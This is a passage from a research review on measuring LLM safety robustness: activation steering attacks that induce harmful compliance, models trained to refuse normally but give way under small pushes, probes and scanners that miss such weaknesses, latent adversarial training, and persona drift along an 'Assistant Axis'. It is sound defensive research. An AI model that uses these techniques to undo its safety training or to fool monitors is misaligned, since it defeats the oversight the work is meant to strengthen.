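Jones and colleagues developed a way to use a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest query in a much larger deployment will be. They found that, among the riskiest queries, the negative natural logarithm of the elicitation probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 0.03% (negative logarithm 8) and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1.8% (negative logarithm 4), the pattern predicts 13.5% (negative logarithm 2) for 10,000 queries and 37% (negative logarithm 1) for 100,000.

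They fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest test queries and compared it with a normal curve fitted to all of the queries, after transforming the probabilities. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The normal curve underestimated that risk 72% of the time, and the new method 34%. When they forecast how many queries would exceed a high probability, the normal curve was wrong by three to four orders of magnitude on average, and the new method by less than one. As with activations, typical cases did not predict the most extreme ones well.

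Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. The forecasts were also accurate in a smaller test that used sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the test and deployment queries always came from the same source, and no attacker adapted to the model, so the method shares two of the reliability index's main weaknesses.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) construct their own input distribution. They draw normally distributed random vectors, convert each one into a prompt and count a failure when the response exceeds a threshold, such as a maximum length. They estimate the probability of failure with a simulation method from structural engineering that breaks a small probability into a series of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event becomes six successive one-in-ten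 events. Constructing the distribution makes the probability well defined, and the simulation sometimes needs only 200 runs, but the prompts are artificial. The estimates varied substantially with how the team constructed the prompts, and the paper doesn't present them as failure rates in deployment.

Researchers could also use output probabilities to calibrate a distance. They could group refused prompts by margin, estimate the probability of a harmful answer in each group, and check whether that probability falls as the margin grows. The relationship wouldn't have to follow Φ(−β). If it held for new and reworded prompts, the margin could replace much of the sampling.

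## What small deliberate changes to activations reveal

Sampling measures how often a model fails when nobody interferes with it. Anyone who has the model's weights can also change its activations as it runs. A small change can then cause a failure that is close to the current activation, even if no prompt would cause it. In the experiments below, the failure is harmful compliance unless stated otherwise.

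### Random pushes in twelve models

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, tested 12 open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests. They added a random vector to the activations at one layer while the model wrote its answer, then repeated the test at every other layer. These are the shares of requests that drew an unsafe answer in six of the models:

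| Model | No push | Push at the worst layer | Push at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7% | 43% | 93% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11% | 33% | 77% |

The middle column is safer to rely on than the last, which counts a request if the push worked at any layer and so gives each request 28 to 80 chances. If each chance had an independent 5% probability of success, at least one of 28 would succeed 76% of the time. The language model that judged the answers also agreed with human labels on only 79% of a sample, and its errors add up over many attempts.

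These perturbations are large, although Gu and colleagues describe them as minor. Their method rescales each random vector to match the average and spread of the activation's values, which makes the two equally long. Adding a random vector of that length turns the activation by roughly 45° and makes it about 40% longer. The main experiments described next use a push of 6% of the activation's length, which turns it by at most 3.4°.

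Direction still matters at this size. Three random vectors gave worst-layer rates of 42%, 56% and 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the direction from the model's gradients raised the rate from 41% to 82% in that model and from 45% to 74% in Qwen2.5-7B.

The effects were strongest in certain layers, which differed between models. They peaked at layer 24 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and at layer 19 in the chat version. The corresponding layers in Llama-3.1-8B were 25 and 17. Some models had several peaks.

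Requests were more consistent than layers. A request that failed at one layer usually failed at many others. Part of this consistency is automatic, because some requests drew unsafe answers even without changed activations. The rest suggests that some refusals are closer to failing than others at whichever layer one measures, as premise 4 requires. Gu and colleagues did not test whether the requests that failed at many layers also fail more often in ordinary use.

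The push also had more effect as the answer went on. Over the first 20 tokens, the next-token probabilities moved steadily further from those of the undisturbed model. Success rates also rose when the models wrote longer answers, up to 100 tokens, but that could be partly because longer answers leave more room for harmful content.

### Models that refuse but give way

Jiang and colleagues asked whether two models could refuse equally well and still differ greatly in how easily a push makes them comply. They started with three small safety-trained models and trained a "dissociated" version of each to have exactly this property. Each cell gives the result for the original model, then for the dissociated one:

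| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, no push | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Probe's separation of compliance from refusal (maximum 1) | 0.995, 0.994 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.989, 0.988 |
| Harmful answers, targeted push | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Harmful answers, random push | 1%, 0% | 5%, 1% | 12%, 7% |
| Steps of harmful fine-tuning before 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 17, 5 | 25, 5 |

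An auditor could collect the evidence in the first two rows without interfering with the model, and it gives no reason to prefer the originals. The targeted push was limited to 6% of the typical activation length at one middle layer. The search for it had no access to the vector that Jiang and colleagues used in training, so it found a weakness independently. Because activations have thousands of dimensions, a targeted push should work better than a random one of the same size in almost any model, so comparing the original and dissociated versions is more informative. The comparison is clearest for Gemma and Llama, because the original Qwen model already failed on nearly half the requests.

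The weakness could be confined to a single layer. Adding a fixed harmful direction at 6% strength raised the dissociated Gemma model's compliance from 0% to 96% at layer 13 but had no effect at any other layer. An auditor who tested that direction only at other layers would have missed the weakness.

### The Latent Vulnerability Score

Jiang and colleagues summarise such tests in the Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS). For a request whose ordinary answer is y, and whose answer under a push δ is y′,

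LVS = max(S(y) − S(y′), 0) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

S is a harmlessness score from a separate model, and higher values mean safer answers. The small constant prevents division by zero. The score for a whole model is the median over requests.

Suppose a push of length 10 lowers harmlessness by 1.4. With natural logarithms, the score is 1.4/2.40 = 0.58. If the same drop took a push of length 100, the score would be 1.4/4.62 = 0.30. A tenfold difference in distance therefore only about halves the score. Jiang and colleagues chose the logarithm to stop a few very long pushes from dominating, but it makes the score a poor substitute for distance.

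The score also depends on the scale of the activations, so Jiang and colleagues compare it only between versions of the same model. At the chosen middle layer, the dissociated versions scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals. The typical difference on individual requests was clearly above zero for Gemma and Llama, but for Qwen the confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 0.22. The dissociated Llama model scored 25.4 at the embedding layer and 0.71 at the middle layer. Jiang and colleagues attribute this difference to the scale of the embeddings, not to the weakness they trained into the model.

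The LVS is informative only for models that already behave safely when their activations are unchanged. An openly harmful model also scores near zero, because its harmlessness cannot drop any further.

### What the probe missed

The probe in the table averaged activations over the tokens of a response and classified the response as refusal or compliance almost perfectly. The dissociated models' responses were refusals, but the probe's margin contained no information about how easily pushing the activations would have changed those responses.

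A different measurement did detect the difference. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a third, openly harmful version of each model and drew a line from the original's mean activation, at 0, to the harmful version's, at 1. At the last token of harmful prompts, the dissociated models' activations lay at 0.98 to 0.99 on this line in the middle layer, even though the models then refused. By the last layer, the activations had moved back to between 0.10 and 0.41.

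So the geometry did contain a warning, but at a different token and along a different direction from those the probe used. An auditor would have to train a harmful version of the model to find that direction. The result also doesn't show that models near the harmful end are generally easy to push, because these models were trained to be both near that end and easy to push.

A further experiment shows that the position of activations alone doesn't determine whether a model complies with a harmful request. Jiang and colleagues copied the dissociated models' middle-layer activations for 60 harmful prompts into the original models. The original models then complied with 17% of requests for Gemma, 55% for Llama and 43% for Qwen, up from 0%, 2% and 13% when they received their own activations back. The dissociated models, which had produced the copied activations, mostly refused the same requests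 and complied with at most 5%. The results differed because the rest of each model processed the same activations differently.

Earlier work cited by Jiang and colleagues shows that changing a model's activations can also make a monitor classify them as harmless while the model still behaves harmfully.

### Little of this in released models

The dissociated models show that such a gap is possible, but not that it is common. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested five publicly released models on 60 harmful requests each, pushing activations at a middle layer. Four were safety-trained, and the fifth, Dolphin, is a Llama model with its safety training undone. No harmful reference versions were available, so for the fixed direction they used each model's own refusal direction, steering away from refusal at 6% strength.

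| Model | No push | Targeted push | Random push | Away from refusal | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B with representation rerouting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin (Llama-3-8B) | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Only Qwen2.5-7B complied significantly more often under a targeted change than under its random control, and only for the refusal direction. None of the safety-trained models resembled the dissociated ones. But with 60 requests, an observed 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

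These results are much milder than those of Gu and colleagues, probably mostly because the changes to the activations were smaller. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B. Here, adding a random vector 6% as long as the activation left the model at 13%, about where it started. Gu and colleagues added random vectors as long as the activation, which took the model from 11% to 43% at the worst layer.

### Whether text can reach the same activations

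Most users can affect a model's activations only by writing prompts. If no prompt produces the activations created by directly changing them, the distance to failure may matter only to people who have the weights.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a version of this objection. A model accepts a limited number of prompts, and each prompt produces one activation at a given token and layer, so the activations that text can produce are separate points with gaps between them. Under standard assumptions about how models are initialised and trained, adding a steering vector almost surely moves an activation into a gap, and no prompt can exactly reproduce the steered activation.

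However, an exact match is a very strict requirement. If the reachable points lay on a line, 0.001 apart, a typical shift would miss all of them but land within 0.0005 of the nearest, and that point would probably have the same effect. The practical question is whether text can get close enough to produce the same behaviour, and Mishra and colleagues leave that to future work.

Their experiments give some evidence that prompts often can't reproduce steered activations. In three models with at most about a billion parameters, they searched token by token for prompts that would match steered activations and found none, although the same search recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations. The closest tokens mostly spelled out the original prompt, which produced the usual unsteered behaviour.

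The researchers also filled the prompt with up to 64 examples of harmful requests being answered. With enough examples, the model complied more often, but its activations moved further from those produced by steering. Prompts can evidently overcome refusal by changing activations in a different way than steering does. So even if it takes a large steering change to make a model comply, a small change caused by a prompt might be enough.

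Jiang and colleagues made one direct comparison using text alone. An automated search for jailbreak strings succeeded on 52% of 25 requests against the dissociated Llama model and 16% against the original. It reached its target opening in a median of 21 steps against the dissociated model and 166 against the original. In this pair, the model that was easier to push with activation changes was also easier to jailbreak. But a small test with 15 simple jailbreak prompts was inconclusive, as success rates rose from 0% to 33% for Llama but fell from 7% to 0% for Gemma. They do not claim that prompting alone is enough to expose such models.

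Larger comparisons give mixed results. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that had been trained to forget hazardous biology. Versions that recovered more of the knowledge when their activations were changed also tended to recover more under text attacks. The correlations were weaker for a separate text attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Among nine versions that differed mostly in their refusal training, there was no clear correlation between the effects of activation changes and of the main text attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out.

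Ranking models by robustness may not require changing their activations. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 33 open models with 727 candidate prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. They checked whether tests needing less compute could predict how often these attacks succeeded. Plain harmful requests ranked the models best, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Changing the token embeddings worked better only when fewer than about 50 requests were available.

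Among the 33 models, small differences in how often they fail on plain requests seem to provide most of the information about which will resist attack. Plain requests were useless for the dissociated models, but nobody had trained these 33 to separate refusal from robustness. Failure rates on plain requests therefore can't be relied on for a model whose developer, or attacker, had a reason to separate the two.

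### Whether training can increase the distance

If short distances to failure are a weakness, developers might train models to have longer ones. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which several groups applied to language models in 2024, does this directly. An adversary perturbs the activations to produce harmful behaviour, and the model learns to behave safely despite the perturbation.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced representation rerouting, which works on the harmful region instead. The method trains a model so that its activations on harmful material are at right angles to the original ones. A model that starts a harmful answer should then produce incoherent text rather than useful help.

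Later tests suggest that both methods protect against some attacks and not others. Mishra and colleagues compared the ordinary Llama-3-8B with a version trained by LAT, counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance:

| Model | No attack | Simple text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama-3-8B | 4% | 93% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B with LAT | 0% | 0% | 91% |

LAT stopped this text attack completely but barely affected the steering. The distance to failure may still have changed. If training had doubled it from 2 to 4 units, a push of 10 units would still succeed on both the original and the trained model. To measure the change, researchers would need to vary the size of the push and find where each model starts to fail.

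The rerouted Llama model in the survey by Jiang and colleagues never complied, but the ordinary version complied with only 2% of requests under the targeted push, so the test left almost no room for improvement.

Che and colleagues tried harder to break the defences, including by retraining the models. Representation rerouting lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 70% to 26%, where guessing gives 25%. The best text attack raised it only to 28%, but the best attack on the model itself, which changed the weights, raised it to 66%. A model can therefore be far from failure in activation space and still fail after a few training steps. In a separate test, every refusal-trained model, including the LAT and rerouted ones, was vulnerable to at least some tampering.

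The choice of perturbations during training also matters. Gu and colleagues trained six models to keep their safe answers under random perturbations at vulnerable layers. The worst-layer success rate fell from 60% to 28% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 36% to 13% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 35% to 30% in Llama-3.1-8B. Training on some layers also helped at others. In Qwen, however, the most vulnerable layer moved from 14 to 19, so an audit that tested only layer 14 would have overstated the improvement.

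*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) found that latent adversarial training (LAT) with a single targeted perturbation in each round left models relatively vulnerable, while training on a varied set made them substantially more robust. The models were tested on the complete set of steering perturbations that the varied training examples came from, so the result is weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar perturbations. Varying the wording of refusals may also help, but Labunets considers it unlikely to be a complete defence.

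Designers can also try to increase a detector's distance to failure, such as the "Latent Robustness Radius" of the prompt-injection detector by Chen and colleagues. The full detector combines votes from several layers, and a harmless input has a separate radius at each layer. Suppose the radii at five layers are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, and an alarm needs three votes. Any push shorter than 4 can cross at most two of the layers' boundaries, so it can't cause a false alarm.

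This third-smallest value is only a lower limit on the radius of the whole detector, not the exact radius as Chen and colleagues describe it, because a single push has to cross all three boundaries. For example, if an alarm needed two votes and the two boundaries were at right angles, at distances 3 and 4, the shortest push that crossed both would have length 5.

The radius measures the distance to a false alarm, not to a failure, so a larger radius does not necessarily mean more safety. For example, raising the alarm threshold by one unit at every layer adds one unit to every radius, but the detector then catches fewer attacks.

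## Whether position predicts harmful behaviour in conversations and across models

Testing premise 4 requires using the positions that text itself produces. Some researchers follow one model through a conversation and check whether its answers become more harmful as its activations move away from their usual position. Others compare models to see whether those with a particular geometry fail more often.

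### An axis for the model's usual character

Developers train a chat model to answer as a helpful assistant, but it can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that tracks how far a model has moved from this default character. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They began with 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle. Five system prompts per role, each combined with the same 240 questions, gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model checked whether each response really took on the role, and the researchers dropped roles with too few successes. Averaging the activations over the response tokens gave a vector for each remaining role. They collected default responses to the same questions, with prompts such as "Respond as yourself", and subtracted:

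Assistant Axis = (mean activation of default responses) − (mean of the role vectors)

This method uses a difference in means to contrast the assistant with many other characters. A high projection means that the model is close to its usual character.

The axis also resembles the direction along which the role vectors vary most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Roles like consultant and reviewer fall towards one end, and roles like ghost and bard towards the other. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. For example, when Qwen was steered this way while playing an economist, it said it was born in São Paulo.

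Character is only one influence on a model's activations. In ordinary chats, the main directions of variation between roles accounted for 19–34% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the response.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues tested when models leave the assistant end by having three other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas for every pairing of a model with a simulated user. The models stayed in the assistant range during coding and writing help. With all three simulated users, they moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical conversations about AI.

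The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variance in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the response had moved since the previous turn. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away.

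A model's projection can also move back during a conversation. In one case, a prompt told Qwen to act as an information broker who facilitates insider trading, and Qwen gave unethical advice. Its projection returned to the assistant range after the user asked for several ordinary explanations. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions, but after this return it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

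The result for coding may not hold in much longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations as coding agents, including one session of 9,643 steps. It found substantial drift in some models, mostly in their tone and how they presented themselves. Summarising the earlier conversation to save space didn't reliably undo this drift.

### From position to harmful answers

The main test of whether position predicts harm used 2,750 opening turns, which Lu and colleagues made by combining the 275 role prompts with ten unrelated questions. They recorded the projection of each first answer, then followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to run a successful ransomware attack. This produced 1.21 million second answers per model.

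Openings further from the assistant end of the axis tended to lead to a larger share of harmful answers. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so a straight-line relationship with position accounts for only 15–27% of the variance in that share.

Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while openings near the far end sometimes did and sometimes did not. Prompts to act as an angel and as a demon moved a model about equally far from its usual character, but the demon prompt led to more harmful answers. The projection measures distance from normal behaviour, not distance to failure, and it shares the weakness of other such distances in that unusual behaviour is often harmless.

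In this test, a high projection was good evidence of safety, but a low one was only weak evidence of danger. A high projection may not be good evidence of safety against other attacks, because the harmful questions in this test were undisguised. A harmful request disguised as a programming task could succeed while the model stays in its usual character, since coding tasks help keep it there.

The correlation also applies to averages over 440 answers. Averaging removes much of the randomness in single answers, so the projection would predict any one answer less well. The role prompt was still in the conversation when the harmful question was asked, so it could affect both the position and the answer. Anyone who read the prompts could guess that a model playing a demon is riskier than one playing an angel, so the projection is worth monitoring only if it predicts harmful answers better than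 a classifier that reads the same text.

How dangerous a persona is can depend on how the model is made to adopt it. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a conscientious, agreeable persona was among the safest when they prompted Llama-3.1-8B to adopt it, but the most dangerous when they steered the model towards it.

The large test assigned roles through prompts rather than letting models drift gradually. Lu and colleagues offer case studies of drift with simulated or role-played users. As Qwen's projection fell, it told a user with growing delusions, "You're touching the edges of something real". Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. These failures are serious but different in kind from harmful compliance, and a few chosen conversations can't show how often drift leads to them.

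### Keeping activations in the normal range

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent harm by limiting how far activations could move along the axis. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation h only if its projection falls below a threshold τ:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1. Suppose τ is 10. If the projection is 4, the minimum is −6, so the formula adds 6v and raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

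They set the threshold near the average for ordinary assistant responses and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful responses to 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a persona fell by nearly 60%, and the combined score on four ability tests did not fall. When they replayed the case studies with capping, the models gave safer answers, such as suggesting that an isolated user also talk to other people.

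Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave success rates of 26–35%. The researchers picked the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the cut could be smaller on new jailbreaks.

Capping is an intervention, so its success supports premise 3 for jailbreaks that work by changing the model's character. That success doesn't make the projection a probability of failure. Models that start inside the normal range can still fail. Without any jailbreak, the three models gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of the harmful questions.

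### A shift that does not explain the behaviour

Fine-tuning can move a model along the same axis. In *Social Priors* (October 2026), Kumar, Eilender and Anderson trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of invented documents about people who use AI. The sets described users who mostly want to help others, users who mostly exploit others, users pursuing legitimate goals of their own, and users simply finishing a task.

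All four kinds of training moved the model away from its original position on the Assistant Axis, including training on documents about helpful users, so the shift alone isn't enough to tell whether training made a model worse. The documents about exploitative users moved it furthest.

The models' behaviour differed too. In a trust game, the model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. Kumar and colleagues applied the published capping settings to see whether the shift along the axis explained the difference in how much the models sent:

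| | Trained on helpful users | Trained on exploitative users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without capping | $5.78 | $4.01 | $1.77 |
| With capping | $5.55 | $3.29 | $2.26 |

The difference grew slightly with capping, but it should have narrowed if the shift had caused it. Each model's responses also continued to agree with its training documents' description of users.

Kumar and colleagues caution that the cap may not remove every change in the model's character. They applied it at layers 46 to 53 but measured the shift at layer 32. They also tested the cap on beliefs and money games but not on malicious requests, although the model trained on exploitative users was more willing than the original to help with these (0.27 against 0.03 on their scale of assistance).

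A second direction distinguished the angel and demon models, but steering along it had little effect on how much money they sent. With the Assistant Axis removed, the difference between the two models ran from roles like caregiver and altruist to roles like saboteur and spy. The cosine similarities were 0.31 to 0.41 in size, well above those for random directions. Steering along the combined persona direction changed the amounts sent by at most $0.09.

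### Scoring models by their trajectories

Positions in different models aren't directly comparable, so Lin and colleagues compare angles. Their method, N-GLARE, records each model's activations in ordinary conversations, in jailbreaks and in conversations that repeat a harmful request plainly. It also uses copies of the jailbreaks in which a fixed refusal replaces the model's reply.

Each conversation traces a path through representation space, turn by turn. Lin and colleagues fit a flat region to the ordinary activations. At each step, they measure the angle between the step and the direction straight out of that region. A small angle means the conversation is heading away from ordinary activations.

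They then compare the angles from two kinds of conversation using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. Calling this the separation, the score for a model is

score = ½ × (separation of jailbreaks from ordinary conversations ÷ separation of plain harmful requests from ordinary conversations) + ½ × (smallest separation of jailbreaks from refusals ÷ largest separation of jailbreaks from refusals)

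The smallest and largest values come from different stages of the conversation. The first half of the score improves when a model's activations separate jailbreaks from ordinary conversation as clearly as they separate plain harmful requests from it. The second half improves when the separation between jailbreaks and refusals is steady. This is less intuitive, since one might expect a safe model's path through a jailbreak to resemble a refusal.

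Lin and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with average results from 21 red-teaming tests, which score a model's answers to attacks. They say they covered over 40 models, but the appendix lists results for 36. They report near-perfect agreement within selected groups of models, which declined mildly as they added more models.

Some individual disagreements are large. In the appendix figures, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 0.16 and Llama-2-7B scores 0.57, yet the Llama 3 model resisted the attacks better on average. The ranking also depends on which jailbreaks are used. With a different set, the average Kendall correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.54, which means about 23% of model pairs swapped order.

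The comparison had no separate set of unseen models, and its baseline was the resources that full red-teaming requires. The plain harmful requests that ranked models so well for Beyer and colleagues would be a harder baseline to beat. N-GLARE would have to match them, or work where they fail, to justify needing access to activations.

Position may be more useful for following one model through training. When Lin and colleagues trained a model towards safer answers, the separation between jailbreaks and refusals changed before the refusal rate did in 74% of runs, typically by about four training steps. The separation did not consistently change before the share of unsafe answers did.

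### A scanner for altered models

A developer who downloads an open model may want to know whether someone has undone its safety training. Google's Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS), described in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), checks for this by measuring the gap between the model's activations for harmful and harmless content, in standard deviations (σ). It flags the model if the gap is too small. A further check compares the direction of the gap with that of a trusted version.

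The test covered 14 versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. The researchers classified each version using a threshold set on the other 13, which may have included related versions. AMS got 10 of the 14 right. With so few versions, this is weak evidence, because coin tosses would get at least 10 right about 9% of the time. The measurements were also noisy, with a typical 95% confidence interval 3.4σ wide.

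The researchers also gave each version 20 harmful requests. Versions with a larger gap between harmful and harmless content tended to comply less. The correlation was −0.546, which accounts for about 30% of the variance in compliance. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.423, and not statistically significant.

The most informative results concern the different ways of undoing safety training:

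| Version | Gap between harmful and harmless | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Models without safety training, or with it trained away | 0.5–1.4σ | – |
| Llama 3.1 with refusal removed from its weights | 3.33σ | Cosine with the original 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B with refusal removed from its weights | 4.54σ | Cosine with the original 0.84 |
| DarkIdol, fine-tuned to comply | 5.45σ | Preserved |

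DarkIdol complied with 97% of the harmful requests, yet it had the largest gap in the table and an unchanged direction. Its activations still distinguish harmful from harmless content, but it no longer refuses. AMS can't detect this kind of change, as its developers acknowledge, but asking the model a few harmful questions would reveal it immediately.

### Equal harm by different routes

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) made three harmful versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one version of each model to imitate harmful answers. They trained another by reinforcement learning, in which a judge model rewarded harmful answers that the version itself wrote. For the third, they removed the refusal direction from the weights. All six versions scored close to the maximum for harmfulness on two sets of direct requests.

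To measure how far each version had moved from its original, Kabir and Tiganj compared how the two arranged the same harmful prompts relative to one another in activation space. They also checked how often the models produced harmful answers with valid content on a further set of prompts:

| Version | Change in geometry | Valid harmful answers, Qwen | Valid harmful answers, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
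| Original | – | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | Smallest | 56.2% | 66.4% |
| Refusal direction removed | Intermediate | 53.8% | 60.0% |
| Imitation of harmful answers | Largest | 54.0% | 30.9% |

In Qwen, the three versions were about equally harmful despite moving by different amounts. In Llama, the version that stayed closest to the original was the most harmful, and the one that moved furthest was the least harmful. Much of that large movement probably reflects general damage to the model. The Llama model trained by imitation scored 2.4% on a test of school mathematics, down from 76.9%.

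The versions trained by reinforcement learning still rated harmful requests as violating policy, much as the originals did. When Kabir and Tiganj told the models to reflect on safety before answering, the harmfulness score of the Qwen version trained this way fell from 5.0 to 1.0, the lowest possible. The score of the imitation-trained Qwen version fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. They interpret this as a general difference between the two kinds of training, but in Llama the scores fell by similar amounts, from 5.0 to 2.7 with reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 with imitation training.

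Restoring the original refusal direction showed a clearer difference between the models. It largely repaired the models that had lost only that direction, partly repaired those trained by reinforcement learning, and did nothing for those trained by imitation. Geometry can therefore help explain how a model became harmful even where it can't measure how harmful the model is. Kabir and Tiganj compared each altered model with its original and made no predictions for unseen models. They also trained each version only once and couldn't fully match the amount of training across versions, so some of the differences might not recur.

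### Position among other models' answers

The strongest predictions for unseen models come from a geometry that doesn't use activations at all. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, gave models the same prompts and used a separate embedding model to turn each answer into a vector. For m prompts, the distance between models A and B is

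D = √((1/m) × the sum over prompts of ‖A's mean answer vector − B's mean answer vector‖²)

Helm and colleagues measured the distance between two models by how differently they answer the same prompts. They placed every model in an eight-dimensional space that preserves these distances as well as possible, then predicted a new model's susceptibility to jailbreaks from its position among models already tested. The method needs only the models' answers, so it also works for models whose weights are private.

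The experiment split 79 models into 50 for fitting and 29 for testing, and repeated the split 200 times. The goal was to use far fewer prompts to identify the quarter of models that a full set of 2,622 prompts broke most often. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if a method finds most of the vulnerable models with few false alarms. Guessing would score about 0.25.

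With 50 prompts, position alone scored 0.87. Combining it with the simplest alternative, a count of how many of the same prompts succeed as jailbreaks, raised the score to 0.94. Position contributed little to the combined score, since the method gave the count 84% of the weight. Position helped most when there were few prompts. With five prompts, position scored 0.67 and the count scored 0.59.

Helm and colleagues also compared their method with predicting the average for all models or for models from the same provider, and with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that allows for some prompts being easier to fail than others. With ten or more prompts, the Rasch model predicted better than position alone. Combining all three kinds of information gave smaller errors than any of them alone, so a model's position seems to provide information that its count of failures doesn't.

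Harmless prompts predicted susceptibility about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, so a developer might learn something about a model's weaknesses from its answers to harmless prompts. But the 50 models used for fitting often included related models from the same provider as the unseen ones, and susceptibility could be harder to predict for an entirely new kind of model.

The same approach worked on 100 versions of one small Gemma model that differed only in their system prompts. Attack success rates ranged from 22% to 80% across these versions, so a single safety score for the model, whether based on activations or anything else, would not reflect that variation.

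A geometry built from models' answers can't capture differences that don't show up in those answers. Jiang and colleagues trained models to refuse normally but stop refusing under a small push. These models would probably be close to the original models in such a geometry, because both respond to ordinary prompts in much the same way.
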